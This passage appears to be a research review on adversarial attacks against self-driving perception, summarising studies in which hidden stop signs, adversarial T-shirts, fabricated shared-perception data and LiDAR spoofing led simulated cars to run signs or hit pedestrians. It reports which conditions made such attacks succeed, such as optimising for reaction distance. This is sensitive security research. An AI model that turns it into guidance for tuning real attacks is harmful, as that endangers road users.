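Wang and colleagues tested whether detector errors lead to driving errors. They used three published attacks that hide stop signs from image detectors, filming printed signs on a road from 45 m to 4 m away and measuring how often each detector missed them. They then applied those miss rates in a simulation with tracking, planning and control.

The most effective attack succeeded in 71.2% of frames, but the simulated car stopped at the line in every run at 25 to 35 mph. The attacks worked best at long range, when the car didn't yet need to react. In one case, the car needed about 15 m to brake, and the detector still reported the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m. When Wang and colleagues optimised the attacks for the distances at which the car had to react, it ran the sign in about 70% of runs on average.

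Braking strength also mattered. With Apollo's tracker settings at 35 mph, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs when the car braked at 3.4 m/s² and in none at 6 m/s². With gentler braking, the car must start braking 36 m before the line instead of 20 m, and the sign was easier to hide at the longer distance.

Published attacks had no effect on driving in the main test, which used stop signs. But when Wang and colleagues tried an existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians, the car hit the person in about 47% of runs, and in 82% with an improved pattern. Their simulation removed detections at random at the measured rates, whereas real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames. Consecutive misses would end tracks more often at the same average rate, so the simulation may understate the danger.

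*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that persistence matters for false objects. In its simulations, pedestrians wore T-shirts with a disguised stop-sign pattern. One pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, and neither did two who stood still with half the pattern each. When the two walked alongside the car and stayed in the camera's view, the car stopped fully in up to 50% of runs.

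An attack doesn't always have to succeed continuously. *AD²* (2026) studied networks that turn sensor data into driving decisions without separate modules, and found that disturbing only some camera frames significantly degraded their driving. Such a network may lack an explicit track count to filter out brief errors. The paper also notes that few attack studies use closed-loop tests, in which the car's reaction changes what its sensors measure next.

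*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated both hiding and creating objects in vehicles that share what they perceive. The attacker sends false data to other vehicles, without placing a physical object. In one case, a false car cutting in made the victim vehicle brake to 18 km/h. In two others, hiding an obstacle at the edge of the lane led to collisions at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h. Both kinds of attack also failed in some cases. One false car stayed far enough ahead that the planner ignored it, and one hidden obstacle reappeared in time because the attacker altered only every second frame. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often such outcomes occur.

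Hiding objects from LiDAR has also led to collisions in simulations. *You Can't See Me* (2022) removed points by laser spoofing, starting 10 to 50 m before an obstacle, and concluded that even a narrow attack angle could lead to a collision. The clearest result for inserted objects is still the traffic cone of Cao and colleagues, which Apollo hit in all 100 simulated runs. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) links LiDAR attacks to traffic and driving software and could support more such tests, though its demonstration measures the loss of accuracy in a 3D detector.

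### Attacks outside experiments

In all of these studies, the researchers ran the attacks themselves, in simulators, on recorded data or in staged tests. None of the studies reports that anyone used an adversarial object against a self-driving car in public traffic. The researchers weren't looking for such cases, though, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence about how often this has happened.

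Such a case could be hard to recognise, because a detector produces the same log entries whether it misses a car with an optimised object on its roof or a car with an ordinary couch there. Investigators would need the raw point clouds, and ideally the object itself, to test whether its shape caused the miss.
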